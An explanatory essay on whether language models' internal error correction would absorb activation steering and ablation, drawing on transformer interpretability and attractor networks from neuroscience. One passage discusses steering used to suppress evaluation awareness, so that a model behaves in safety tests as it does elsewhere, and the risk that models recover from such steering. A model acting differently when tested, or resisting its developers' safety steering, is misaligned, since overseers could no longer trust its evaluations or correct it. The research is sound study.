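# Would internal error correction make language models resist activation steering and ablation?

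## Steering, ablation and what it would mean to resist them

A large language model is a neural network, almost always a transformer, that continues text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with access to the model's internals can change these numbers partway through and see how the text changes. Activation steering adds something to the activations to change how the model behaves. Ablation removes the contribution of one part of the network so that researchers can learn what that part does. Both techniques rely on the rest of the network to carry the change through to the output. Some brain circuits instead return to their earlier activity after a small disturbance. If language models contain error correction of that kind, they might remove a researcher's change along with their own noise.

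### From tokens to scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. A series of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, made of several heads that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Several of the experiments below use Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

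Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so if a and m are the outputs of attention and MLP at layer l, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities. A normalisation step divides the stream's vector by its size before each layer's parts take it in, and again before the final scores are computed, so the vector's direction matters much more than its length.

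Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream is a sum, so whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. To cancel a disturbance, a later component has to write a vector that points the other way. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads already do this in ordinary operation, reading information and writing its negative back, perhaps to free up space.

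Models seem to represent concepts as directions in activation space, and to use more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can work in small artificial networks. The network places its feature directions (one for each concept) almost at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. A nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of this noise, which is one reason to expect some error correction in language models.

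### What researchers do to the stream

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes v by running the model on a prompt that expresses the wanted property, such as love, and on one that expresses its opposite, such as hate, then subtracting the second activation from the first. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives a less noisy vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used at least 30 pairs per concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, many of them interpretable. A researcher can reuse the same v on any prompt, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*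 (2026) notes that its effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on all the computation that follows.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines several forms of ablation. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input drawn at random. All three remove what the component computed about the current text. But the replacement can also do harm, which Li and Janson call "spoofing", by giving later layers misleading information or a combination of values that never came up in training.

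To see how large the effect is, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage the usual methods measured there came from the replacement, and a large drop in performance is weak evidence that the component mattered much. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive, because the pruned model had to keep more components to perform well.

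Researchers can also remove a direction instead of a component. They scale v to length 1 and replace h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the part of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write that part back in if it is removed at only one layer.

An example with a stream of only two numbers shows the differences. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so h contains two units of v. Suppose one head wrote (0.5, 1) of h and everything else wrote (1.5, 0).

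| Operation | New h | Amount along v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Steering with α = 5 | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Removing the direction v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Zero-ablating the head | (1.5, 0) | 0.9 |
| Mean-ablating the head, if its average output is (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 1.6 |
| Resample-ablating the head, if its output on another text is (−0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

Zero-ablating the head deletes everything it wrote but leaves the 0.9 units of v that came from elsewhere. Removing the direction deletes what every component had written along v, while the head still runs.

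### Direct effect and total effect

The final scores come from a sum, so a researcher can calculate how much one head's output adds by itself to the score of the right next token, with the normalisation factor held fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) identifies this with the direct effect in causal inference. The total effect is the whole change in the score when a researcher alters the head and lets every later component react.

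Rushing and Nanda (2024) give an example of self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right token's score, and a researcher ablates it, reducing its contribution to about zero. One would expect the score to fall by at least 0.5, because later components that depended on the head should also do worse, but it falls by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda call the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, self-repair.

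The 0.3 is only a gap between two measurements, and several things can produce it, even though the name "self-repair" suggests a mechanism. Another head may have begun to supply the answer, or a component that had been counteracting the ablated head may have become less active once there was less to counteract. Normalisation also contributes. Without the head's output, the vector is usually shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

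### Absorbed, compensated, overridden

An intervention is absorbed when its effect shrinks through the later layers and the output ends up close to what it would have been anyway. Researchers look for this by running the model on the same text with and without the change and comparing the two streams layer by layer. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B with three measures: the cosine similarity of the two streams (1 means they point the same way), the ratio of their lengths, and how much of the difference between them still lies along the injected vector. After an injection, the similarity rose back towards 1 and the part along the vector decayed exponentially. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that an intervention at an early layer turned one narrow part of the stream by about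 100 degrees. By the penultimate layer, that part was back within two degrees of its original orientation in all seven dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token).

These measures can suggest absorption where there is none. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow from layer to layer, so a disturbance of constant size becomes a smaller share of the stream, and the similarity rises even if nothing has removed the disturbance. The part along v can also fall because later layers have already used it and written the results in other directions. Hahami and colleagues saw something like this when they injected a vector into one of ten sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, so the vector had changed the answer before it faded. Evidence of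 absorption therefore has to include an unchanged output.

When a model compensates for an intervention, the altered component stays altered and another component makes up the loss. The total effect is then smaller than the direct effect, and the contributions of particular later components rise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, three heads help the model write "Mary". The right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads reduces that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Rising contributions alone are circumstantial evidence of compensation, so Gong and colleagues removed the three heads again while freezing the outputs of the backups their method had identified at their normal values.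 The margin then dropped sharply.

An overridden intervention affects the output at first, but later text reverses it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards a feature for positions of the human body. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and went on to explain probability while the steering was still on. A second language model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. Successful restarts like this made up 3.8% of the steered answers from that model and under 1% in four smaller ones. Comparing streams at a single token would miss these restarts, because the reversal shows only over the length of an answer.

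A badly chosen vector can look like any of these from the outside, because the behaviour also fails to follow the steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. Every type worked on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. Vectors worked better when the individual activation differences used to build them pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes the unreliability to the fact that steering adds one constant offset, which cannot approximate a behaviour that corresponds to different shifts on different inputs. In such a case, the added vector may reach the last layer at full strength, with no component countering it, and still not produce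 the behaviour, whereas a better vector at the same strength would.

### Three views and what hangs on them

The absorbing view holds that a network that denoises its own activity would also pull activations back after an intervention, as a system returns to an attractor (a state its activity goes back to after a small disturbance). Fernando and Guitchounts report attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The selective view holds that correction suppresses meaningless changes but lets through changes along the model's own feature directions. In support of this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that small pushes barely altered later layers, and that pushes along single candidate features took effect at smaller angles than pushes along mixtures of two. The remaining view attributes most apparent resistance to poor vectors, normalisation and counterweights rather than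 to correction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the counterweights already oppose the ablated component in the untouched model.

The best way to steer a model depends on which view is right. If networks counteract interventions in general, steering has to be stronger or applied at more layers, which does more damage to the model's other abilities. If they correct selectively, the remedy is to find the directions the model itself uses. If they correct little, better vectors and better measurement should be enough.

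Developers can use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, so that its behaviour in safety tests resembles its behaviour elsewhere. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, warns that this could fail as models get better at recovering from steering. Its author tried to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test was informal and used very few questions, and the author suspects that larger models simply recall facts more redundantly, which would not require them to correct the steering. McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could also protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, though the model cannot distinguish such an attacker from a developer who steers it for safety.

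Researchers use ablation to find which components produce a behaviour, and they usually take a small change in the output to mean that a component is unimportant. In the GPT-2 case, this inference would lead them to wrongly dismiss three heads that write the answer. A safety audit that relied on it could miss the components it was meant to find.

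## The view that a denoising network would absorb interventions

Noise and steering vectors both make the activation that reaches the later parts of a network differ from what it would normally be. A mechanism that shrinks such differences without information about their source would shrink both. Physicists and neuroscientists have studied networks that do this since at least the early 1980s, and the view that a denoising network would absorb interventions applies their mathematics to language models.

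### Hopfield's network

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a memory that recovers a whole item from a partial or faulty version of it. Hopfield's example was a journal reference that someone looks up with the author's name misspelt. The memory is a network of units that are either on or off, written here as +1 and −1, with a weight w(i,j) connecting each pair. Units update one at a time, in random order. To update, unit i adds up the values of the other units, each multiplied by the weight w(i,j) connecting it to i, and becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

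To store a pattern p, Hopfield set the weight between units i and j to w(i,j) = p(i)p(j), which is +1 if the two units have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they have opposite values. To store several patterns, he added the weights for each. Neuroscientists call this a Hebbian rule, after Donald Hebb's idea that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

Hopfield then defined an energy for every state s of the network:

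E = −½ Σ w(i,j) s(i) s(j), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

If unit i changes by Δs(i), the energy changes by −Δs(i) times the sum that the unit receives. The update rule always changes a unit in the direction of that sum, so the product of the change and the sum is positive and the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop at one where no single update would lower the energy. That state is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction.

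In a network with 100 units and one stored pattern, let M be the number of units that match the pattern minus the number that don't. The overlap with the pattern is M/100. Each unit receives an input of M − 1 toward its stored value if it currently matches the pattern, and M + 1 if it doesn't. The network's energy is −(M² − 100)/2.

| Units flipped | Overlap | Received by a matching unit | Received by a flipped unit | Energy | Where the network ends |
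| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 99 | – | −4,950 | Stored pattern |
| 20 | 0.6 | 59 | 61 | −1,750 | Stored pattern |
| 60 | −0.2 | −21 | −19 | −150 | Opposite pattern |

With 20 units flipped, every unit receives a push towards its stored value. The 80 matching units stay as they are, and the other 20 flip back, so the pattern is fully restored once each unit has updated. With 60 flipped, every unit receives a push away from its stored value. The flipped units stay flipped and the other 40 join them, because the pattern's mirror image has the same energy and is also an attractor. The network therefore erases a small intervention but enlarges one that flips more than half the units.

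The network also withstands ablation. If a researcher sets 20 units to zero and holds them there, each of the remaining 80 still receives a total input of 79 in its stored direction, so none of them changes. Hopfield noted that the failure of individual units affects the memory only weakly.

When a network stores several patterns in the same weights, each one adds noise to the recall of the others. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units. The network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when it started with up to five units different from that pattern, and about 20% of the time when it started with 12 different. Recall deteriorates badly once the number of patterns exceeds about 15% of the number of units.

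### Cleaning up a noisy population

Brains also represent continuous quantities, such as the direction in which an object moves, using the joint activity of many neurons. This is called population coding. In MT, a visual area of the monkey brain, each cell fires most for its own preferred direction and less for directions further away. A cell's average response to each direction is its tuning curve, and single responses vary around that average. *Information Processing with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2000) gives the example of a cell that averages 20 spikes a second for some movement but might fire at 18 on one occasion and 22 on another. If the responses of 64 such cells are plotted in order of preferred direction, they form a noisy hill centred near the true direction.

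The maximum-likelihood estimate is the direction that would make the observed activity most probable. When the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every cell, one can find this estimate by sliding a smooth hill along the noisy one until the squared distance between them is smallest. Pouget and Zhang, in *Statistically Efficient Estimation Using Cortical Lateral Connections*, showed that a network can do this fitting by itself. They connected 64 units in a ring, started them with the noisy hill, and let them act on each other. The activity settled into a smooth hill, and with Gaussian noise the position of its peak estimated the direction as accurately as the theoretical limit allows.

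In each round of updating in Deneve, Pouget and Latham's *Divisive Normalization, Line Attractor Networks and Ideal Observers*, a unit pools the activity of its neighbours, squares the result, and divides it by the total activity around it. Pooling averages out the noise but widens the hill of activity, squaring narrows it again, and division keeps the overall level steady. The network estimated the orientation and fineness of a striped pattern. The variance of its estimates was 16.6% above the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator can reach. A simpler method, which combines the neurons' preferred values, had a variance 3,833% above the bound.

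Deneve and colleagues also analyzed small deviations from a clean hill. Each round of updating multiplies such a deviation by a matrix, and all but one of the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions) are below 1. Most of the deviation therefore shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. The part that slides the whole hill sideways does not shrink, because the hill must be able to rest at any position.

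Changing the activity of one neuron in such a network would add one more piece of noise, and how much of it survived would depend on the neuron. Pouget and Zhang calculated how far the final hill moves when the starting activity of each unit changes slightly. Units whose tuning curves are steep at the true direction moved it most. Units at the peak, which are the most active, and units tuned to distant directions hardly moved it. *Statistically Efficient Estimation Using Population Coding* (Pouget, Zhang and colleagues, 1998) suggested that connections within the cortex may serve to clean up noise that is uncorrelated between neurons. Deneve and colleagues proposed that every layer of the cortex may do this for the layer before it. This version of the idea carries over most easily to a transformer, which is also a stack of layers.

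### What a transformer would have to clean up

Superposition creates noise inside a language model. According to *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), when k features are active in a vector of d numbers, a component that reads one feature picks up interference of about √(k/d). With 40 active features and the 4,096 numbers of Llama 3.1 8B, the interference is about 0.1, compared with a reading of about 1 for an active feature.

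An error of 0.1 does little harm once, but each layer of a deep network passes its errors on to the next. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed "error correction" layers to handle this, which let a network of width d imitate a logical circuit with roughly d^1.5 parallel signals over many steps. The designs in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) rely on the ReLU, a common nonlinear step that turns negative numbers into zero. If the noise is small enough, the ReLU removes it completely, so a feature that should be absent reads exactly 0.

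Two neurons are enough to illustrate this. Suppose that x is the reading of a feature, and that the neurons together compute

2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75).

The result is 0 for any x below 0.25 and 1 for any x above 0.75. Interference of 0.1 therefore has no effect, whether the feature is present or absent. A steering vector that raises an absent feature to 0.2 also has no effect, but one that raises it to 0.8 switches the feature fully on. Hopfield's network likewise cancels weak interventions but lets strong ones take full effect.

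These networks show that error correction is possible and useful, but their designers chose the weights by hand, so they don't show that training a language model produces it. The layers that Hänni and colleagues analyse also replace the old vector with a new one. In a residual stream, each layer's output is added to the old vector, so the noisy reading would remain along with the clean one until some component subtracted it.

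### Attention as retrieval

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, found a closer link between the two kinds of network. They devised a Hopfield network whose state ξ and stored patterns x₁ to x_N are vectors of ordinary numbers. Its update rule is

new ξ = Σ pᵢ xᵢ, with p = softmax(β xᵢ·ξ).

The network compares the state with each stored pattern by taking their dot product. The softmax turns these N numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the new state is the weighted average of the patterns. The constant β determines how strongly the best match dominates. As in the 1982 network, updates never increase the network's energy.

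An attention head does the same calculation. The current token supplies the state (its "query"), the tokens it can attend to supply the stored patterns (their "keys"), and β is one over the square root of the number of entries in these vectors. The stored patterns therefore come from the text the model is processing, not from facts it learned in training. The head then multiplies the average by another matrix before adding it to the stream. Real heads don't meet the condition that *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) gives for an exact match, which is a single head whose matrices leave the vectors unchanged.

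Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and noise has moved the state from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.3). With β = 8, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so one update moves the state to (0.98, 0.02), and its distance to (1, 0) falls from 0.36 to 0.03. With β = 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the update produces a blend of the two patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the error left after one update shrinks exponentially as the patterns become better separated. The error after a single update matters for the comparison with transformers because a model runs each layer only once per token.

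In BERT, an early language model from Google, most heads turned out to average over groups of tokens instead of retrieving a single token. Many heads in the lower layers averaged over a very large share of the text.

In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained a single attention layer to remove noise. In one task, the layer received 500 clean vectors of 16 numbers, all in the same 8-dimensional subspace, and one more vector from that subspace with noise added. It had to return the clean version of the last vector. The best method deletes everything outside the subspace and shrinks what is inside it by a third, which reduces the expected squared error from 16 to 5.3. Ordinary training produced this solution. If someone had steered the noisy vector in a direction outside the subspace, the layer would have erased the steering entirely.

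Smart and colleagues showed that the trained layer takes one step downhill on a Hopfield-type energy, and that one can also take smaller steps. A step of size r gives

new h = (1 − r)h + r × (retrieved pattern).

When r = 1, the retrieved pattern replaces the old state, as in their trained layer. To take a step of r = 0.2, a transformer layer would have to add 0.2 × (retrieved pattern − h) to the stream, writing a fifth of the pattern and subtracting a fifth of the existing state, h. Elhage and colleagues found hints of components that write the negative of what they read, so models may be able to do this subtraction.

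### How much of a push would survive

The idea that layers gradually improve a state is common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes the residual stream as iterative refinement. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reviews work that treats layers as moments in time. In one such model, the vectors of different tokens behave like particles that attract each other and form clusters as they move through the layers.

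If refinement of this kind also removes deviations, its effect builds up quickly. For example, if each layer removed 20% of the difference between the disturbed stream and the undisturbed one, 80% of the disturbance would remain after one layer, 64% after two, about half after three, and 1.2% (0.8²⁰) after 20.

If a researcher instead repeats the push at every layer, each layer removes a fifth of the total before the researcher adds another v. The total levels off at 5v, where the fifth removed equals the v added.

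| Removed by each layer | One push, after 20 layers | Push repeated 20 times | Level at which it settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 20 v | keeps growing |
| 5% | 36% | 12.8 v | 20 v |
| 20% | 1.2% | 4.9 v | 5 v |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 2.0 v | 2 v |

The absorbing view can therefore be tested. Without correction, 20 pushes leave about 20 times as much in the stream as one early push, but if each layer removes 20% of the disturbance, they leave several hundred times as much. If the view is right, a single push should also decay exponentially, as Hahami and colleagues found for the part of the disturbance along the injected vector, and ablating a direction at one layer should have much less effect than ablating it at every layer.

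### Layers are not rounds of updating

Hopfield's proof doesn't apply to a transformer. It requires symmetric weights, meaning that unit i affects unit j as strongly as j affects i, and a network that applies the same weights repeatedly. Each transformer layer has its own weights, so there is no reason to expect all the layers to lower the same energy. Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, and it produces its output after the last one whether or not its activations have settled. Hopfield contrasted his network with earlier ones whose connections mostly ran forwards, and attributed all his interesting results to strong feedback. A transformer has no such feedback while it processes a single token, because information runs only forwards through its layers.

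The residual stream also doesn't shrink disturbances by itself. *Beyond Logits* (2026) compares a model's residual streams for a clean and a noisy input, and derives an upper limit on the gap between them. Each layer can multiply the gap by at most 1 + K, where K measures how strongly the layer's output responds to changes in its input. If K is 0.1 in each of 32 layers, the gap could grow as much as 21-fold. It may well grow less or shrink, but any shrinking has to come from what the layers have learned.

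Strong correction would also be harmful. When Smart and colleagues applied their denoising step repeatedly, as a Hopfield network does, the estimate could get worse because it drifted to a distant attractor and no longer depended on the noisy vector. A language model has to keep different inputs distinct through all its layers, so it can't pull everything towards a few fixed states. Smart and colleagues leave open whether several layers with different weights could usefully share the denoising.

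Defenders of the absorbing view can give up most of the comparison with Hopfield. They only need layers, on average, to bring a disturbed activation closer to the states usual at that depth. The layers don't need identical weights for this. If 15 layers each removed 25% of a deviation and five others each enlarged it by 10%, about 2% would be left at the end. Symmetric weights also matter less than the proof suggests. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random, asymmetric weights, and they usually still settled into a stable state. For one such set of weights, 50 different starts led to only two or three outcomes.

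The network also doesn't have to reach a stable state to remove noise. Pouget and Zhang's ring could take several hundred rounds to become stable, but most of the gain in accuracy came in the first five or six, and none came after about 20. Deneve and colleagues' network needed only two or three. They thought it likely that the noise would disappear in those rounds even if the activity later died away and the clean hill was not a stable state. By these counts, 32 layers would give a language model more than enough rounds to remove noise.

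This reply weakens the view's prediction, though, because the model could return to a usual state that differs from the one it would have been in without the intervention. A steering vector might move the activation from one usual state to another, as flipping 60 units did in Hopfield's network, and the later layers would then have nothing to correct.

### Feedback through the text

A transformer has feedback when it writes more than one token, because it adds each token it chooses to the text and runs the same layers with the same weights on the longer text. Over a whole answer, it is therefore a recurrent network, and choosing a token can remove small disturbances completely. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and that token leads by 2.57, a push that reduces the lead to 1 leaves the text unchanged. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, the same push lowers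 the top token's chance against its nearest rival from 93% to 73%, so more of the disturbance gets through. Even when the text stays the same, attention can still carry the disturbed activations of earlier tokens to later ones.

The loop can also make a disturbance larger, because once a wrong word is in the text, the model continues from it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) interprets false answers as a basin of attraction that the model enters early in its answer. In the study, patching layer 20, which means overwriting its activations with those from another run, corrected 12.5% of false answers when done at a single step of the answer and 33.3% when done at four steps. This fits the prediction that repeated interventions succeed where a single one fades. But a single patch at the first step, the most effective time, corrected 29.2%, so timing may explain much of the difference.

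Patches that turned correct answers into false ones worked equally well at every step. A model that generally cleaned up disturbances should have resisted those patches too, at least once it had begun the correct answer. If the basins are real, the false answers are more stable than the correct ones. The theory allows this, because an attractor only has to be stable, not correct. About 10% of Hopfield's random starts ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

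## The view that correction is selective and lets meaningful changes through

Deneve, Pouget and Latham's network removed almost every small deviation from its clean hill of activity, but it did not undo a shift of the whole hill, because the hill's position encodes the value the network represents. On the selective view, which starts from this exception, useful correction must preserve changes in meaning, and a good steering vector makes such a change.

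### A line along which activity can move

One of the simplest circuits with this property holds the eyes still. The brain moves the eyes with short commands, and a group of neurons adds these up and maintains the total, which keeps the eyes in place. Kleinfeld (2022), in *Linear recurrent networks*, derives how such a circuit behaves, using Sebastian Seung's 1996 picture of its resting states.

Let r be the list of the neurons' firing rates, W the matrix of connection strengths between them, and τ the time over which a single neuron's activity fades without input. A small deviation δr from a resting state then changes according to

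τ dδr/dt = −δr + W δr.

The first term is the natural decay of activity, and the second is what the network feeds back. Some patterns of activity, the eigenvectors of W, come back with the same shape, multiplied by their eigenvalue λ. If the connections are symmetric, any deviation is a sum of these patterns, and each one evolves by itself:

amount at time t = starting amount × e^(−(1−λ)t/τ).

A pattern persists when λ is 1, because feedback replaces exactly what decays, and fades within a few multiples of τ when λ is near 0. A circuit with one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest near 0 is a line attractor. It can stay at any point on a line in the space of firing rates, and it returns to that line from any other state.

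In the simplest version of Kleinfeld's two-neuron example, each neuron excites itself with strength 0.5 and inhibits the other with strength 0.5. The pattern (1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 1, and the pattern (1, 1) an eigenvalue of 0. Suppose τ is 100 milliseconds and an electrode raises the first neuron's rate by 10 spikes a second. This push, (10, 0), is the sum of (5, −5) and (5, 5). Half a second later, less than 1% of (5, 5) remains, but (5, −5) is unchanged. The second neuron now fires 5 fewer spikes a second than before, even though the electrode didn't stimulate it. Eye position depends on the difference between the two rates, so the eyes have moved. Raising both rates by 10 would have been a larger push, but it would have had no lasting effect.

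A brain circuit needs precise connections to sustain even one pattern of activity. Kleinfeld calculates that a single neuron with a time constant (τ) of 100 milliseconds needs feedback of 0.99 to hold its activity for 10 seconds, and that at 1.01 the activity is unstable. In a transformer's residual stream, by contrast, a signal persists unless a layer changes it, so the layers have to act to remove noise. The selective view requires only that they do so in some directions and not in others.

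### A heading signal

Mammals track which way they are facing with a circuit of several thousand neurons, each of which fires most for one heading. Models of this circuit arrange the neurons in a ring like Pouget and Zhang's, and the position of the hill of activity represents the animal's estimate of its heading. The possible hills form a continuous attractor, a one-dimensional set of resting states within a space with one dimension per neuron.

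Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, calculate how much noise an attractor network removes. If the network has N neurons and its resting states form a K-dimensional set, it erases noise in N − K dimensions. Random noise keeps about √(K/N) of its size, which is 2% for a ring of 2,500 neurons. The network does not correct this remainder, so the hill of activity slowly wanders, with a variance proportional to KT/N after time T. A push entirely along the ring keeps its full size.

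The ring has to leave this direction free because the hill must follow the animal's head. In the models, two coupled copies of the ring have slightly offset connections, so that one pushes the hill clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The pushes balance while the head is still. When the head turns, a velocity signal strengthens one copy and the hill moves around the ring. If the ring cancelled all displacements, it would cancel this one too, and the animal would lose track of its heading. Khona and Fiete also consider the other extreme, a network that can rest in any state and so could register every change but would correct nothing.

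The states that a language model reaches on natural text may likewise form a small part of its activation space, often called a manifold. Its layers could pull stray activations back towards the manifold, but they couldn't cancel the difference between "he" and "she", because the rest of the sentence depends on it. A transformer has no feedback while it processes a token, but this kind of correction would not require it. Khona and Fiete note that a few feedforward steps can also reduce errors, and that a feedforward projection onto a few dimensions quickly erases disturbances in the others.

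However, steering adds a straight vector, while the manifold may be curved. Suppose the resting states form a circle of radius 1 in three-dimensional space, and correction moves the state to the nearest point on the circle. Suppose also that the state starts at (1, 0, 0), a heading of 0 degrees.

| Push | State after the push | Heading after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0.5), out of the circle's plane | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0° |
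| (0.5, 0, 0), straight outwards | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0° |
| (0, 0.5, 0), along the circle | (1, 0.5, 0) | 27° |
| (0, 2, 0), the same direction, four times as long | (1, 2, 0) | 63° |
| (−1.5, 0, 0), inwards past the centre | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 180° |

Pushing four times as hard along the circle turns the heading only a little more than twice as far, and no push in that direction can turn it past 90 degrees. Stronger steering can therefore have diminishing returns even if the model lets the meaningful part of a push through. In the last row, correction would have erased a smaller push in the same direction, but this one is large enough to reverse the heading.

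### Noise that looks like a signal

There is also a limit on what any correction could achieve, whatever its mechanism. Let f(s) be the average response of a population of neurons to a stimulus s, such as the angle of a line. Let f′ be the change in that average when s increases by one small unit, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how much each neuron varies and how much the neurons vary together. The linear Fisher information is

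I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′.

It sets an upper limit on the precision (one divided by the variance) with which a decoder that takes weighted sums of the activity can estimate s. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* splits the noise into two parts, Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ, where the second part lies entirely along f′ and ε is its variance. The information then follows from

1/I = 1/I₀ + ε,

where I₀ is the information the population would carry if it had only the noise in Σ₀. More neurons usually raise I₀, but they do nothing about ε.

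For example, suppose each neuron's average response changes by 0.1 per degree and each neuron has independent noise with a variance of 1, so I₀ is 0.01 times the number of neurons. The best estimate is off by about 0.32 degrees with 1,000 neurons and about 0.03 with 100,000. Adding noise along f′ equivalent to a jitter of 0.5 degrees makes ε 0.25 and raises the error to 0.59 degrees with 1,000 neurons and 0.50 with 100,000.

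Noise along f′ changes the activity in nearly the same way as a small change in the stimulus, because f(s + δs) is approximately f(s) + δs f′. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* says this noise "looks exactly like the signal", and explains that the cortex inherits it when its input comes from a smaller population of neurons. A mechanism that removed this noise would also remove the effects of real changes in the stimulus.

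Neuroscientists disagree about how much of this noise brains contain. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs of the ceiling it would impose. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of about 18,000 to 21,000 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice viewing stripes tilted by 43 to 47 degrees. The strongest noise overlapped with f′ too little to impose a ceiling. In one mouse, the projected information kept growing roughly with the square root of the number of neurons. But Moosavi and colleagues proved that, in a random sample from a larger population, only noise of the form ε f′f′ᵀ can cause a ceiling. The disagreement matters little for steering, because a researcher adds the f′ direction deliberately, whether or not natural noise contains it.

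A steering vector made from pairs of sentences estimates a meaningful change. If v is the difference between a model's activations on "She ran home" and "He ran home", adding v to the activation for "He ran home" gives the activation for "She ran home". A later layer that received only the resulting activation could not detect the intervention.

However, later layers receive more than one vector. If a researcher steers only the last token, attention can still bring in the unsteered activations of earlier tokens, which carry the word "he". The brain's compass can similarly use external cues, such as landmarks, to correct a wrong heading. Steering every token removes much of the evidence from earlier tokens. An averaged vector can also differ from the change that would have occurred in a particular sentence, and the model could correct that difference while leaving the shared part alone.

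### When features outnumber dimensions

On the ring, the network can separate noise from signal by direction alone, but superposition makes this impossible. If a stream of 1,000 numbers holds 10,000 features, their directions fill the whole space, so any push overlaps with many of them and the network can't safely delete any set of directions. Noise still differs from signal in that it activates thousands of features weakly, while signal activates a few strongly.

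Hänni and colleagues show why a network that computes in superposition has to use this difference. The basic operation in their networks is AND, which switches on a new feature when two existing ones are both on. A single layer can compute many ANDs at once, but with small errors that could grow exponentially over many layers. They therefore put a correction layer after every AND layer, which doubles the depth of the network.

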